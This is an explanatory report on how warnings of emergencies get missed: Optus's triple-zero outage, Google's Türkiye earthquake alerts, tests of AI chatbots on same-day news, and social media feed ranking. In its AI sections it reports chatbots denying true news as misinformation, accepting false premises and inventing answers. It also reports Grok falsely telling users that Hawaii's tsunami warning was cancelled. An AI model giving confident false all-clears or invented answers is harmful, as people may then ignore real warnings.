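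Five customers accurately described the failure to Optus, though the graphs did not show it. They rang its call centre in Manila, the first at 10:13 Australian eastern time and the last at 14:11, according to TelSoc. Optus's first public account put the earliest complaint at about 9 a.m., and in its Senate timeline the calls came over about three hours. EFTM (2025), an Australian technology site, quotes Schott's finding that these callers had heard "complete silence" when they dialled Triple Zero.

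Staff escalated none of the callers' reports of the Optus triple-zero failure. They followed a script that told them to check whether the caller was in immediate danger and then look for a technical fault in the caller's phone or the nearby network. One caller ended up asking for advice on buying a new handset. The telecommunications ombudsman had also passed complaints about the failure on to Optus, according to *What we know about Optus triple-zero outage response* (de Silva and Godde, 2025).

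Optus call centre staff had not heard of any outage, so they assumed that each caller had a technical problem, according to the review quoted in Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Rue similarly told The Nightly that the contact centre had "no red flags" because the network team had not detected the failure. Customer calls could have revealed what the monitoring had missed, but the call centre relied on the monitoring to interpret the calls, so Optus did not have two independent ways to detect the outage. None of the five reports reached someone able to act.

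Optus recognised the failure after another institution reported it. The South Australian Ambulance Service rang three times, starting at 13:15 according to ACS or 13:31 according to TelSoc. An Optus representative replied that the company knew of no outage but escalated the report, and engineers began to make test calls. Optus declared a major incident at 13:51, more than thirteen and a half hours after the failure began. It told Nokia to unlock the equipment at 14:20, and by 14:34 it had confirmed that emergency calls were working. If TelSoc's time for the last complaint is right, that customer rang 20 minutes after Optus had declared a major incident and still reached someone who did not know about it.

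These times allow a rough estimate of how much longer the outage lasted because of each missed sign. Optus took between 63 and 79 minutes to confirm a repair after the ambulance service's first call. At that speed, escalating the first customer's complaint at 10:13 would have ended the outage at about 11:30, about three hours sooner. Following up the second overnight alert would have ended it at about 02:00, more than twelve hours sooner. By this estimate, the engineers' failure added several times as much delay as the call centre's, which has attracted a good deal of attention.

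Schott called it "astounding" that engineers could overlook alerts because an upgrade was under way. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about how complex systems fail, objects that this is hindsight. It argues that network staff receive ambiguous signals all the time, and that the review made little effort to find out why ignoring these had seemed reasonable. The objection is fair for the first alert, since upgrades do set off harmless alarms. It is less persuasive for the second, because by then someone at Optus had doubts, and a few test calls could have settled them.

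Even after the repair, Optus did not know how many people the outage had affected. It told the government that afternoon that about ten calls might have failed. Nokia searched its data and found none of the failed calls, because they had never reached the part of the network that keeps the records. Engineers had to devise another way to find them. They had identified 100 affected customers by 19:50 and more than 500 others by about midnight.

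News of the deaths also spread slowly. A customer told Optus of the first death at 20:43, during a call to check on people who had failed to get through, but Rue did not hear of it until the next morning. Optus informed the public at a televised press conference at 17:45 on 19 September, about 41 hours after the failure began. Telstra said it first became aware of the incident from that press conference, although it had received text messages from Optus the previous afternoon. In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging that it had breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times.

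### Türkiye, 6 February 2023: a warning nobody could miss

At 04:17 on 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye. It and a second large earthquake that afternoon killed more than 50,000 people in the country. Google was running an earthquake alert service there that used Android phones as sensors. When many phones lying still in one area detect shaking at once, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's size and position and send alerts to phones further away. The alerts can arrive seconds before the strongest shaking.

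The service has two levels of alert. "Be Aware", for light shaking, is an ordinary notification. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone, so it was the only one likely to wake anyone at four in the morning.

The BBC reported in July 2025 that Google had sent 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake. About ten million people were close enough to have received one, some with up to 35 seconds' notice. Roughly half a million people received the weaker alert. In a paper published that month in the journal *Science*, Google researchers and colleagues traced the failure to the software that estimated the earthquake's size. It had put the magnitude between 4.5 and 4.9, which made the expected shaking far too weak and the danger area far too small. When the researchers ran a revised version on the same earthquake, it produced ten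 million Take Action alerts.

Nobody who was asleep when the alert should have sounded could have reported that it was missing. People knew about the earthquake, but not necessarily that they should have received a warning. Those who did know could assume that their phone had been offline, that they had switched the feature off, or that they lived too close to the epicentre to be warned in time. Someone had to compare the alerts people received with those they should have received to find the failure, and only Google had the full record of what it had sent.

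In 2023 the BBC's *Newsnight* visited cities in the earthquake zone and could not find anyone who had received a warning before the first earthquake. Google maintained at the time that the system had worked. The interviews gave good reason to doubt Google's claim within six months of the earthquake, but they could not establish whether the service had reached a few hundred people or a few million. That figure took 29 months to come out. The delay made no difference to the people caught in the earthquake, but for more than two years other countries had to judge whether to depend on the service without knowing how it had performed in such a severe earthquake.

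### Would AI have made these failures harder to find?

Generative AI played no part in these three failures. FirstEnergy's alarms and Google's alerts came from conventional software, and people took the calls in Ohio and Manila. Since people can also fail to act on accurate reports, it would be wrong to compare an AI system with an ideal operator who believes every caller.

An AI system answering Optus's customers might have done better or worse than the call centre, depending on the information it had. If it had checked the company's list of known outages, found nothing and suggested restarting the phone, it would have repeated the call centre's mistake. It would have done so with every caller, whereas a human agent occasionally departs from the script. But each agent in Manila may have heard only one of the five complaints. Software that compared all incoming calls could have detected that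 several people had reported the same rare and dangerous fault in one day.

The reports that finally got through also came from institutions that called repeatedly. AEP rang FirstEnergy three times, and the ambulance service rang Optus three times. AEP had a technician at the substation who could check its end of the power line, whereas a customer with one phone cannot easily rule out a fault in that phone. If automation handled only customers' calls, institutions could still argue with a person. If it also answered the ambulance service, a report like the one that ended the Optus outage would get through only if the software passed on information that contradicted the company's own data.

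These cases are poor evidence of how often reports go missing. Investigators reconstructed the calls to the minute because tens of millions of people had lost power or because callers had died. When an operator takes an odd phone call seriously and prevents an outage, nobody investigates. Smaller failures that people missed in the same way may still be unknown.

The Türkiye case is the closest parallel to AI assistants. Millions of people depended on one company's software, each saw only what arrived on their own phone, and the company kept the records. If an assistant wrongly told thousands of people that their tap water was safe, each would see one plausible answer and have nothing to compare it with. Outsiders could ask the assistant the same question during the emergency, whereas the BBC's reporters had to travel from city to city months later and ask people what they remembered.

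## How reliable are AI assistants about an emergency that has just begun?

Several groups have tested AI assistants while emergencies were still unfolding. The assistants were mostly accurate about events that journalists had already covered, but did much worse when they didn't search the web or found the wrong page. For a local outage that began a few minutes ago, a relevant page may not exist yet.

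### How an assistant answers a question about today

An AI assistant's language model is trained on text that ends at a cutoff date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026, when every model's cutoff was more than a year old. For today's news, an assistant therefore depends on retrieval, the process of searching for pages and selecting which ones to answer from.

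An AI assistant answers a question about a new event in four steps. Software first determines whether the question needs a web search. If it does, the model writes search terms, and a search engine returns pages from its index, a stored record of the web. The assistant then picks a few of those pages to read. Finally, the model writes a reply using their contents and what it learned in training.

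The first step failed for some assistants on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity's assistant also denied it, and added that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. By then the capture was major international news, so many pages about it were available.

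Wired called such answers expected behaviour, because the models' training had ended before the raid. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disputes this. The centre put Wired's question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concluded that the software had probably not searched when Wired asked. Searches use computing power and slow the reply, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions need one. They do not disclose how this routing works, so the explanation is hard to confirm.

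A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system made the error because it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing to it. Such a filter could be a particular problem in emergencies, because a true report of something unprecedented can look like a hoax.

Companies also give their models different instructions about recent events. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok, the chatbot built into X, that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff. Anthropic's published instructions had Claude explain that it often can't know about events after its cutoff. Suzgun and colleagues quote both but warn that other differences between the products could equally explain how they perform.

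### When there is nothing to find

Suppose a water main bursts at 3:10 p.m., and at 3:20 a resident asks an assistant why the tap is dry. The utility may have had a few calls, but nobody has published anything. The assistant searches and finds a report of a burst main in the same town last year, or the utility's general advice on low pressure. Even after the utility posts a notice, the search engine has to index it and rank it above older pages with the same words.

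A large outage can also go unreported online at first. Complaints about Microsoft's outage in November 2026 took more than an hour to start climbing, so an assistant that searched the web half an hour after the outage began would probably have found nothing, however good its software was.

The assistant might then accurately reply that it found no reports of a problem. How much this should reassure the resident depends on how likely the assistant was to find a report if there was a problem. Suppose the resident thinks the fault is equally likely to be in the house or in the street. If a main has burst, the assistant has a 5% chance of finding a page about it after ten minutes and a 90% chance after six hours. Finding nothing after ten minutes should lower the resident's estimate of the chance of a burst main from 50% to 49%. Finding nothing after six hours should lower it to 9%. The assistant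 may give the same answer both times, and the resident cannot easily tell how reassuring it should be.

The resident still knows that the tap is dry, but may now call a plumber instead of the utility, so the utility gets one fewer report. Optus's call centre also mistook a wider fault for a local one when it looked for faults in callers' phones. If the water is contaminated but looks normal, the resident can't see that anything is wrong and may drink it.

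Ordinary web search also can't return a page that nobody has written yet. But it lists pages, often with dates, so someone who finds only reports of last year's burst water main can tell that they are old. An assistant may leave out the dates when it summarizes the results.

### 2,100 questions from the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues ran their test every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. They collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned each service's articles into 25 questions a day, 2,100 in all. Each question was about a specific detail, such as the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur, and had five possible answers. The six chatbots answered every question with web search switched on.

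The six assistants chose the right answer 88.1% of the time on average, and four scored above 90%. When other researchers began a similar test in 2022, the best systems that could look things up scored only about 60%.

The table gives each chatbot's scores, including those from a smaller test in which the questions contained a false statement.

| Chatbot | All questions answered correctly | Hindi questions answered correctly | False-premise questions answered correctly | False premises noticed |
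|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

On 6 April the researchers gave the chatbots one day's questions both with the five answer options and without them, as real users would ask them. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70% and 71% without them, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. The drop was about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini.

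In the version of the test without answer options, a reply such as "I could not find..." counted as wrong. That is reasonable for testing whether chatbots can find the news, but it makes the score less useful for judging safety in an emergency. Someone told that the assistant found nothing may be more likely to look elsewhere than someone given a false answer.

The researchers also switched off web search for the American and Canadian questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4 went from less than one error a day to about twelve, out of 25 questions. The chatbots still beat the 20% expected from chance because they knew the background to many stories and could rule out some options. That would not help much with questions about a water main that burst ten minutes ago.

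### Why the chatbots got things wrong

Most errors came from retrieval. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. The sorting is approximate, since all three models agreed on only about half of the answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that when a chatbot did find the right page, it almost always took the right answer from it.

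One of these errors concerned a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Gemini 3 Pro was asked when a town councillor had learned that his wife was safe. It did not have the BBC's article, so it inferred a time of 15:30 from reports that the school's lockdown had begun at 13:20 and lasted more than two hours. That was plausible, but the councillor had heard nothing until after 17:00, at least ninety minutes later.

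Retrieval failures were concentrated in questions about very local details, which suggests that assistants would have difficulty with a neighbourhood outage. The Hindi results also suggest this. Accuracy on Hindi questions averaged 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The models read and write Hindi well, but they often answered from English pages that reported different facts. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, from an English-language industry site, but the BBC Hindi article said 7%. Many of the Hindi failures involved village incidents, local administration or remarks by people whom English-language media had barely covered.

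Part of the Hindi gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear. But like those villages, a small American town with one thinly staffed news site has few pages about it.

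Assistants also depend on access to news pages. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its articles without permission, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it. Claude still answered nine in ten questions correctly, presumably because other outlets had reported the same facts. If only one local newspaper's website reports a burst main, and that newspaper blocks AI companies, an assistant may have no other source.

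Asking a second chatbot is only a partial check. The chatbots cited different sources (Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%), but the researchers found similar wrong substitutions across all four companies' products. They attribute this to shared weaknesses in how search systems handle different languages. A second assistant also doesn't provide independent confirmation if it relies on the same few web pages as the first.

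### Questions that contain a mistake

People in an emergency often have some of the facts wrong. To test how chatbots handle this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news and gave them to four of the chatbots. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. The options included the BBC's description of the nine people who had died. Choosing "Insufficient information to answer" counted as correct.

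The same four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false premise, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, close to the 17% expected from chance with six options. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because it sometimes detected the mistake and still chose a wrong option. Even then, detecting the mistake is better for the user than missing it, because a warning gives them a reason to check.

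A resident who has heard a rumour might ask why the power station exploded when a substation has flooded. If the assistant accepts the premise, it may look for an explosion and leave the resident more confident in the rumour. The researchers regard this part of their study as a test of the chatbots' limits, not a measure of how often they fail in everyday use. They wrote the mistakes in the questions deliberately, and real users may make different ones.

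### What the test left out

Every question in the study came from an article that the BBC had already published. A journalist had learned of each event, checked it and written it up, and the story was among the day's top fifteen. The study therefore measures how well chatbots find and repeat recent news, not how they answer questions about a local event that nobody has reported, which is the situation in the first minutes of most outages.

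The BBC is also easier to find in a search than most local outlets, so the scores may overstate the chatbots' accuracy even for published news. Companies have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which may well make fewer of these errors. Stronger models can write better search terms and choose better pages, but they can't retrieve a page that doesn't exist. The study also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether someone with an ordinary search engine would have done better or worse.

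### Why another study found problems in 45% of answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a much less favorable result, in which journalists judged 45% of the assistants' answers to have at least one significant problem. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. The journalists, from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

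The 45% includes answers with significant problems other than false statements. The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own, so a true statement with a link to the wrong page could count. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Gemini raised the sourcing average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any other assistant.

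Suzgun and colleagues checked only whether the chatbot got one fact right. The EBU's questions also included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which has no agreed answer, and its testers asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. The fairest comparison is between the EBU's 20% for accuracy and the roughly 30% of answers that Suzgun and colleagues marked wrong on questions without answer options. But these figures come from different products tested months apart, and the EBU's questions were not about that day's news.

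The EBU's results for individual questions are more useful for emergencies. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had happened about two months earlier, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The EBU concluded that assistants struggle most with fast-moving stories, in which a page that was correct when published may since have become outdated.

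The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier round of BBC research. The share of answers with a significant problem had fallen since that round, though, from 51% to 37% on the BBC's own questions.

### Do newer models admit what they don't know?

When a search finds nothing, a model can report that or guess. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures a related tendency by asking models difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives wrong answers to 20 of the remaining 40.

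The rates differ widely between models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, and Carbon also had the best overall score, so a model can guess rarely and still know a lot.

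This is only indirect evidence about emergencies, because the test measures models' recall, not how they describe a search that finds nothing. But it suggests that language models don't inevitably make up answers. When a search finds nothing, whether the assistant says so or invents an answer may therefore depend heavily on which assistant a resident uses.

### A tsunami warning that Grok said was over

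On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean, including one issued for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. Grok then repeatedly told X users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning, according to an SFGATE report that The Star reprinted as *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. One post put the cancellation at 3:23 p.m. and added that "Hawaii is safe".

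The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., more than seven hours after its supposed cancellation. The waves arrived during the evening and did no major damage. Four minutes after falsely saying the warning had been cancelled, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Two people who asked minutes apart could therefore have made opposite decisions about whether to leave the coast.

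The authorities had already recognised the danger and published a warning, but Grok contradicted it and cited sources. This error was worse than finding no reports, because a false all-clear can lead people to disregard a warning they have already received. It is not known how many people believed Grok.

Users also complained about inaccurate tsunami information in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, although at least one critic had added a term to the search to make a summary appear. Google replied that its search updates quickly from new web pages and that it now showed a dedicated tsunami alert. By 2026 Google had switched off the summaries for some searches about breaking news and showed original reporting instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). That should help during a tsunami, but it may help less when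 someone asks why the tap is dry before any news story exists, because the software would have little to indicate that the question was about breaking news.

Grok had shown similar inconsistency a month before the tsunami. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that in the first days of the war, Grok had trouble judging AI-generated images and videos, and telling whether accounts on X belonged to official Iranian sources. During a local outage, the same weakness could lead an assistant to repeat an impostor's post as if it came from the utility.

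Publishing a correction does not fix every assistant's answers either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about false stories before and after it published articles debunking them. In one case, Grok and one Gemini model used the article to correct their answers, while two other Gemini models kept giving wrong information. A utility that corrects an error on its website can't assume that people who ask an assistant will get the correction.

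### What people gain from asking

People have reasonable motives for using chatbots for news. In the 2026 Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 39% of these users said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news. The most common activity, at 42%, was asking follow-up questions, and 33% used chatbots to translate news into their preferred language.

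These benefits could matter a great deal in an emergency. A boil-water notice may not cover whether it is safe to bathe a baby, and the utility's phone line may be busy. Someone who has just moved to the country may not be able to read the notice. An assistant can answer the question or translate the notice in seconds. If the user pastes the notice into the chat, the assistant doesn't have to find the right page, the step where most of the errors in February's test occurred. Assistants are therefore likely to be more reliable at explaining a warning that someone already has than at establishing whether there is one.

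An assistant can also help people recognize an emergency sooner once the first reports exist. It can read a utility's notice, a local news story and a council statement faster than a person can, and pass on the information to someone who would not have known where to look. The high scores on same-day news suggest that this already works well for events that large outlets cover.

### How many people depend on them?

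Few people rely on chatbots alone. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's survey, 10% of people used one for news in a given week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source of news. In a town of 10,000 adults that matched these averages, about 100 would depend mainly on AI for news, and it takes only a few of the other 9,900 to spread word of a power cut.

Among the youngest adults, 17% used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The figure was 14% in South Korea and 4% in the United Kingdom, according to Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). People who follow the news closely were also more likely to use chatbots, so a chatbot is less likely to be their only way of hearing about an emergency.

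The survey probably understates how often people would turn to AI during an outage. It covered standalone chatbots but not the AI summaries in search results, which people see without choosing to. Also, someone who asks ChatGPT why the internet is down may not think of that as getting news.

Users could catch some errors by opening the pages that an assistant cites. Of the people surveyed, 4% said they always or often do this from a chatbot, and 19% said so for search engines. Only 9% of people in those countries used chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to a little under half of those users. The figures are self-reported, so some people may exaggerate. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than users of search engines to say that they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Checking sources would help against a false claim like Grok's, which a user could look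 up on the warning centre's own site. It helps less when the assistant has found no reports, because there is no page to open.

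## Do ranked social media feeds speed or slow local warnings?

When a street loses water, a resident may post about it long before an AI assistant can find a web page about it. Whether neighbours see that post depends on how the social network orders its feed, and the largest networks no longer show the newest posts first by default.

More people now get news from social media and video networks than from any other kind of source. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts their average reach across 48 countries and territories at 54%, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. The networks took the lead because the audiences for television and news sites fell more than theirs did. In 2021 television reached 64%, news sites and apps 63% and the networks 56%, according to Press Gazette (2026).

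People often use the networks to follow established news organisations, so these figures don't mean that half the public has stopped following journalists. But 12% now get news only from social and video networks, twice the share in 2020. In a town of 10,000 adults with average news habits, that would be 1,200 people, compared with about 100 who depend mainly on AI.

### How X picks posts

X has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, which makes the feed unusually easy to study. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the 2025 code to trace each decision back from the finished feed to its source.

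When someone opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the others come from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, covering 15 kinds of reaction. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

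score = (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (repost weight × chance of a repost) + (like weight × chance of a like) + …

After some adjustments, the highest-scoring posts go to the top. X (2026) describes a newer version that uses the same kind of sum, with a prediction model based on Grok. Reactions such as blocking the author count against a post. The newer version drops posts that are "too old", but X doesn't state the limit. X lists no separate bonus for new posts, though the model may have learned to favour them.

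### "No power on my street"

The table compares the score of a resident's hypothetical 9:05 p.m. post, "No power on my street", with that of a dog video, for one follower who lives nearby and another in a different city. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and reports that X had cut the reply weight to 5 by August 2026. The last column assumes the other two weights stayed the same.

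| Post and reader | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Chance of a like | Score with 2023 weights | Score with the lower reply weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, follower nearby | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1.37 | 0.52 |
| Power cut, follower in another city | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Dog video, either follower | 1% | 3% | 15% | 0.24 | 0.16 |

If someone posts about a power cut and then about a dog, a ranked feed will probably show a nearby follower the power cut first, because people who have also lost power are likely to reply. A follower in another city will probably see the dog first. Both results seem reasonable, and a ranked feed can therefore show a local warning to the people it affects.

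For that to happen, the model has to predict that the nearby follower will reply, so it needs some sign that the two people live near each other. X says its software loads the user's IP address, which gives a rough location, but doesn't explain how the ranking uses it.

A neighbour who doesn't follow the resident is less likely to see the post. The software has to pick it out of all the posts by strangers, largely based on what the neighbour has reacted to before, and few people have reacted to posts about local power cuts. If the software does consider the post for the neighbour's feed, the default settings that Bekavac and Mayer found cut its score by a quarter because the neighbour doesn't follow the resident. If the post is a reply to someone else's post, the settings cut the remaining score by another quarter, leaving 56% of the original score. X can run the feed with different settings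 and doesn't publish them all.

A utility's dispatchers learn more from six calls about an outage than from one. X's current model, however, scores each post independently of the other candidates for the feed, so forty posts about the same outage don't raise one another's scores during scoring.

Moderation software can remove a warning. Thred, a youth culture site, reports that Facebook's automated moderation blocked wildfire alerts after mistaking them for spam and clickbait. X's code includes optional filters for posts that Grok labels as spam or violent, but Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of either label, so outsiders can't tell from the code whether Grok would label a burst of near-identical posts about a power cut as spam.

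### When the warning has changed

If the power comes back at 10:30 p.m., a neighbour who opens X at breakfast may still find "No power on my street" near the top of the feed. The post can still rank high because it is less than 48 hours old, the neighbour hasn't seen it, and overnight replies may have raised its score. An outdated post about a power cut is confusing, but an outdated post saying that a road away from a wildfire is open could be deadly if the fire has since reached the road.

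*Trusted Weather Sources and Social "Media-rology"*, part of a Penn State weather course, warns that a tornado alert may appear in a feed a couple of days late. In early 2023, the first ten posts in Twitter's ranked feed had a median age of 15 hours, compared with 1.5 hours in its time-ordered feed.

Twitter, as X was then called, introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes the older feed, which Twitter kept for a group of users as a comparison. It showed only posts that accounts the user followed had written or reposted, with the latest first. Someone who looked at 9:10 p.m. would find a friend's 9:05 post near the top, however a ranking algorithm would have scored it. But a post by a neighbour whom the user didn't follow would appear only if someone the user followed reposted it.

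Old warnings could reappear in the time-ordered feed too, because it sorted reposts by when they were shared rather than when they were first posted. A repost of yesterday's flood warning could appear above today's all-clear.

People also have to be checking their feeds to see a warning promptly. In 2014, when Twitter still ordered posts by time, the National Weather Service's office in Norman, Oklahoma, posted a test message and asked people to repost it. Many didn't get it for 15 to 20 minutes, a government weather researcher told the radio station KGOU. Unless the text gave the time, they couldn't tell which event it was about. Writing "as of 9:05 p.m." in a warning helps whether the feed is ranked or ordered by time.

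Some apps don't let users sort posts to see the latest first. TikTok didn't during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, according to *Social media platforms are not built for this*. Users could find frightening videos from people near the fires, but had trouble finding out where the shelters were.

### Posts as earthquake detectors

People at the scene can usually post before a reporter can publish. *Newswire versus Social Media for Disaster Response and Recovery* (2019) matched tweets about disasters with news articles on the same subject, and about 92% of the tweets came first. The researchers matched them afterwards, so the figure doesn't show how hard it would have been to find those tweets before the articles existed.

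Software can search for such posts as they appear. *Ranking of Social Media Alerts with Workload Bounds in Emergency Operation Centers* (2018) describes several systems that did this for earthquakes. In Japan, Sakaki and colleagues trained a program to recognise tweets from people feeling an earthquake and send out alerts. In their 2010 test, it detected 96% of the earthquakes that Japan's weather agency rated 3 or higher on its scale of shaking, and its alerts went out well before the agency's broadcasts.

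Earle and colleagues at the US Geological Survey (USGS) used a simpler method in 2011, a program that looked for sudden jumps in the number of tweets containing the word "earthquake" in several languages. In five months of data, it found 48 earthquakes and raised two false alarms. About three-quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the start of the earthquake, which is faster than seismic detection in regions with few seismometers. The USGS catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes in the same period, but only a small fraction of them were widely felt.

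A neighbourhood power cut is much harder to detect from public posts than an earthquake. An earthquake can shake millions of people in the same few seconds, so the jump in posts is obvious even if very few of them post. If a blown fuse cuts off power to 300 homes with 700 residents, and one resident in 200 posts about it publicly in the first ten minutes, the detector has three or four posts to find, and they may not name the street. A citywide failure would be far easier to detect.

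These detectors took posts directly from Twitter's data service, so feed ranking couldn't delay them, but they depended on Twitter continuing to supply the data. In 2023 the company ended most free access, so anyone running such a detector had to pay or find another source. Researchers' access has remained in dispute, and Bekavac and Mayer note that it was one of the three grounds for the European Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025. A public service that detects emergencies from posts on one company's platform can therefore lose that source through a business decision, even if residents keep posting.

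Feeds can also spread an official warning quickly. Claims Journal's *Weather Service in Oklahoma Runs Social Media ‘Tornado Drill’* (2014) reports that a test post on Facebook reached 46,000 users within 15 minutes and more than 290,000 within an hour. Only about one in six of the people reached within the hour had received the post in the first 15 minutes, and people may have no more time than that before a tornado hits. A weather service official advised people to have at least three sources of tornado warnings, such as a phone app, a radio station and a television meteorologist.

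More recent experience is also mixed. When a tornado killed 17 people in and around Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, residents relied on social media for warnings and damage reports. *Study explores social media's role in tornado disaster communication* (Gayman, 2026) summarises research by the media scholar Cory Armstrong, who found that social media still left gaps in rural and underserved communities.

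### Popular posts crowd out news

The best measurements of how ranking affects news come from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Several hundred American users installed software that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each kind of feed. News organisations had written 27% of the posts in the time-ordered feed but only 11% in the ranked one.

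Official accounts made up about 5% of posts in both feeds, so they fared no worse under ranking. Ranking on X therefore seems to reduce the visibility of reporters who call the utility more than that of the utility itself. On Facebook, however, the US National Hurricane Center once complained that only a small percentage of its page's 260,000 followers still saw its updates, according to International Business Times' *Twitter Weather Updates More Valuable Than Facebook Announcements*.

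Posts in X's ranked feed also had more likes, with a median of 933, compared with 40 in the time-ordered feed. Some of this gap must exist because older posts have had longer to collect likes. But a resident's new post about a power cut starts with no likes. A quarter of the posts in the time-ordered feed had four likes or fewer, while such posts were rare in the ranked feed. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default.

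Gauthier and colleagues studied political opinions in ordinary weeks, so they measured what people saw, but not how late anyone learned of an emergency. During a disaster, people may look for news more actively or switch to the time-ordered feed.

Ranking is only partly responsible for which topics rise to the top of social media feeds. When researchers grouped tweets from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, 24 of the 50 most active topics were about dogs caught in the floods and only seven were public safety messages, according to Crisis Response Journal. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions will show more dogs because people like them, but people would have posted about dogs anyway.

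### Canada's wildfires without news links

In August 2023, Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in response to a new Canadian law that would require large platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta was still extending the block to all Canadian users on 16 August, when the authorities ordered about 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife because of a wildfire.

Residents could still write that a road was closed, but they couldn't share a broadcaster's story about it. Some posted screenshots of articles instead, which made outdated information more likely because a screenshot doesn't change when the broadcaster updates the story.

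Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, accused Meta of putting profits ahead of people's safety. Meta replied that people could still use its services to find information from governments and emergency agencies and tell friends they were safe. Most of Yellowknife's residents left within days, so the evacuation order clearly reached them. The block is more likely to have mattered for details that changed by the hour, such as which roads were open, and for evacuees hundreds of kilometres away who were trying to follow events at home.

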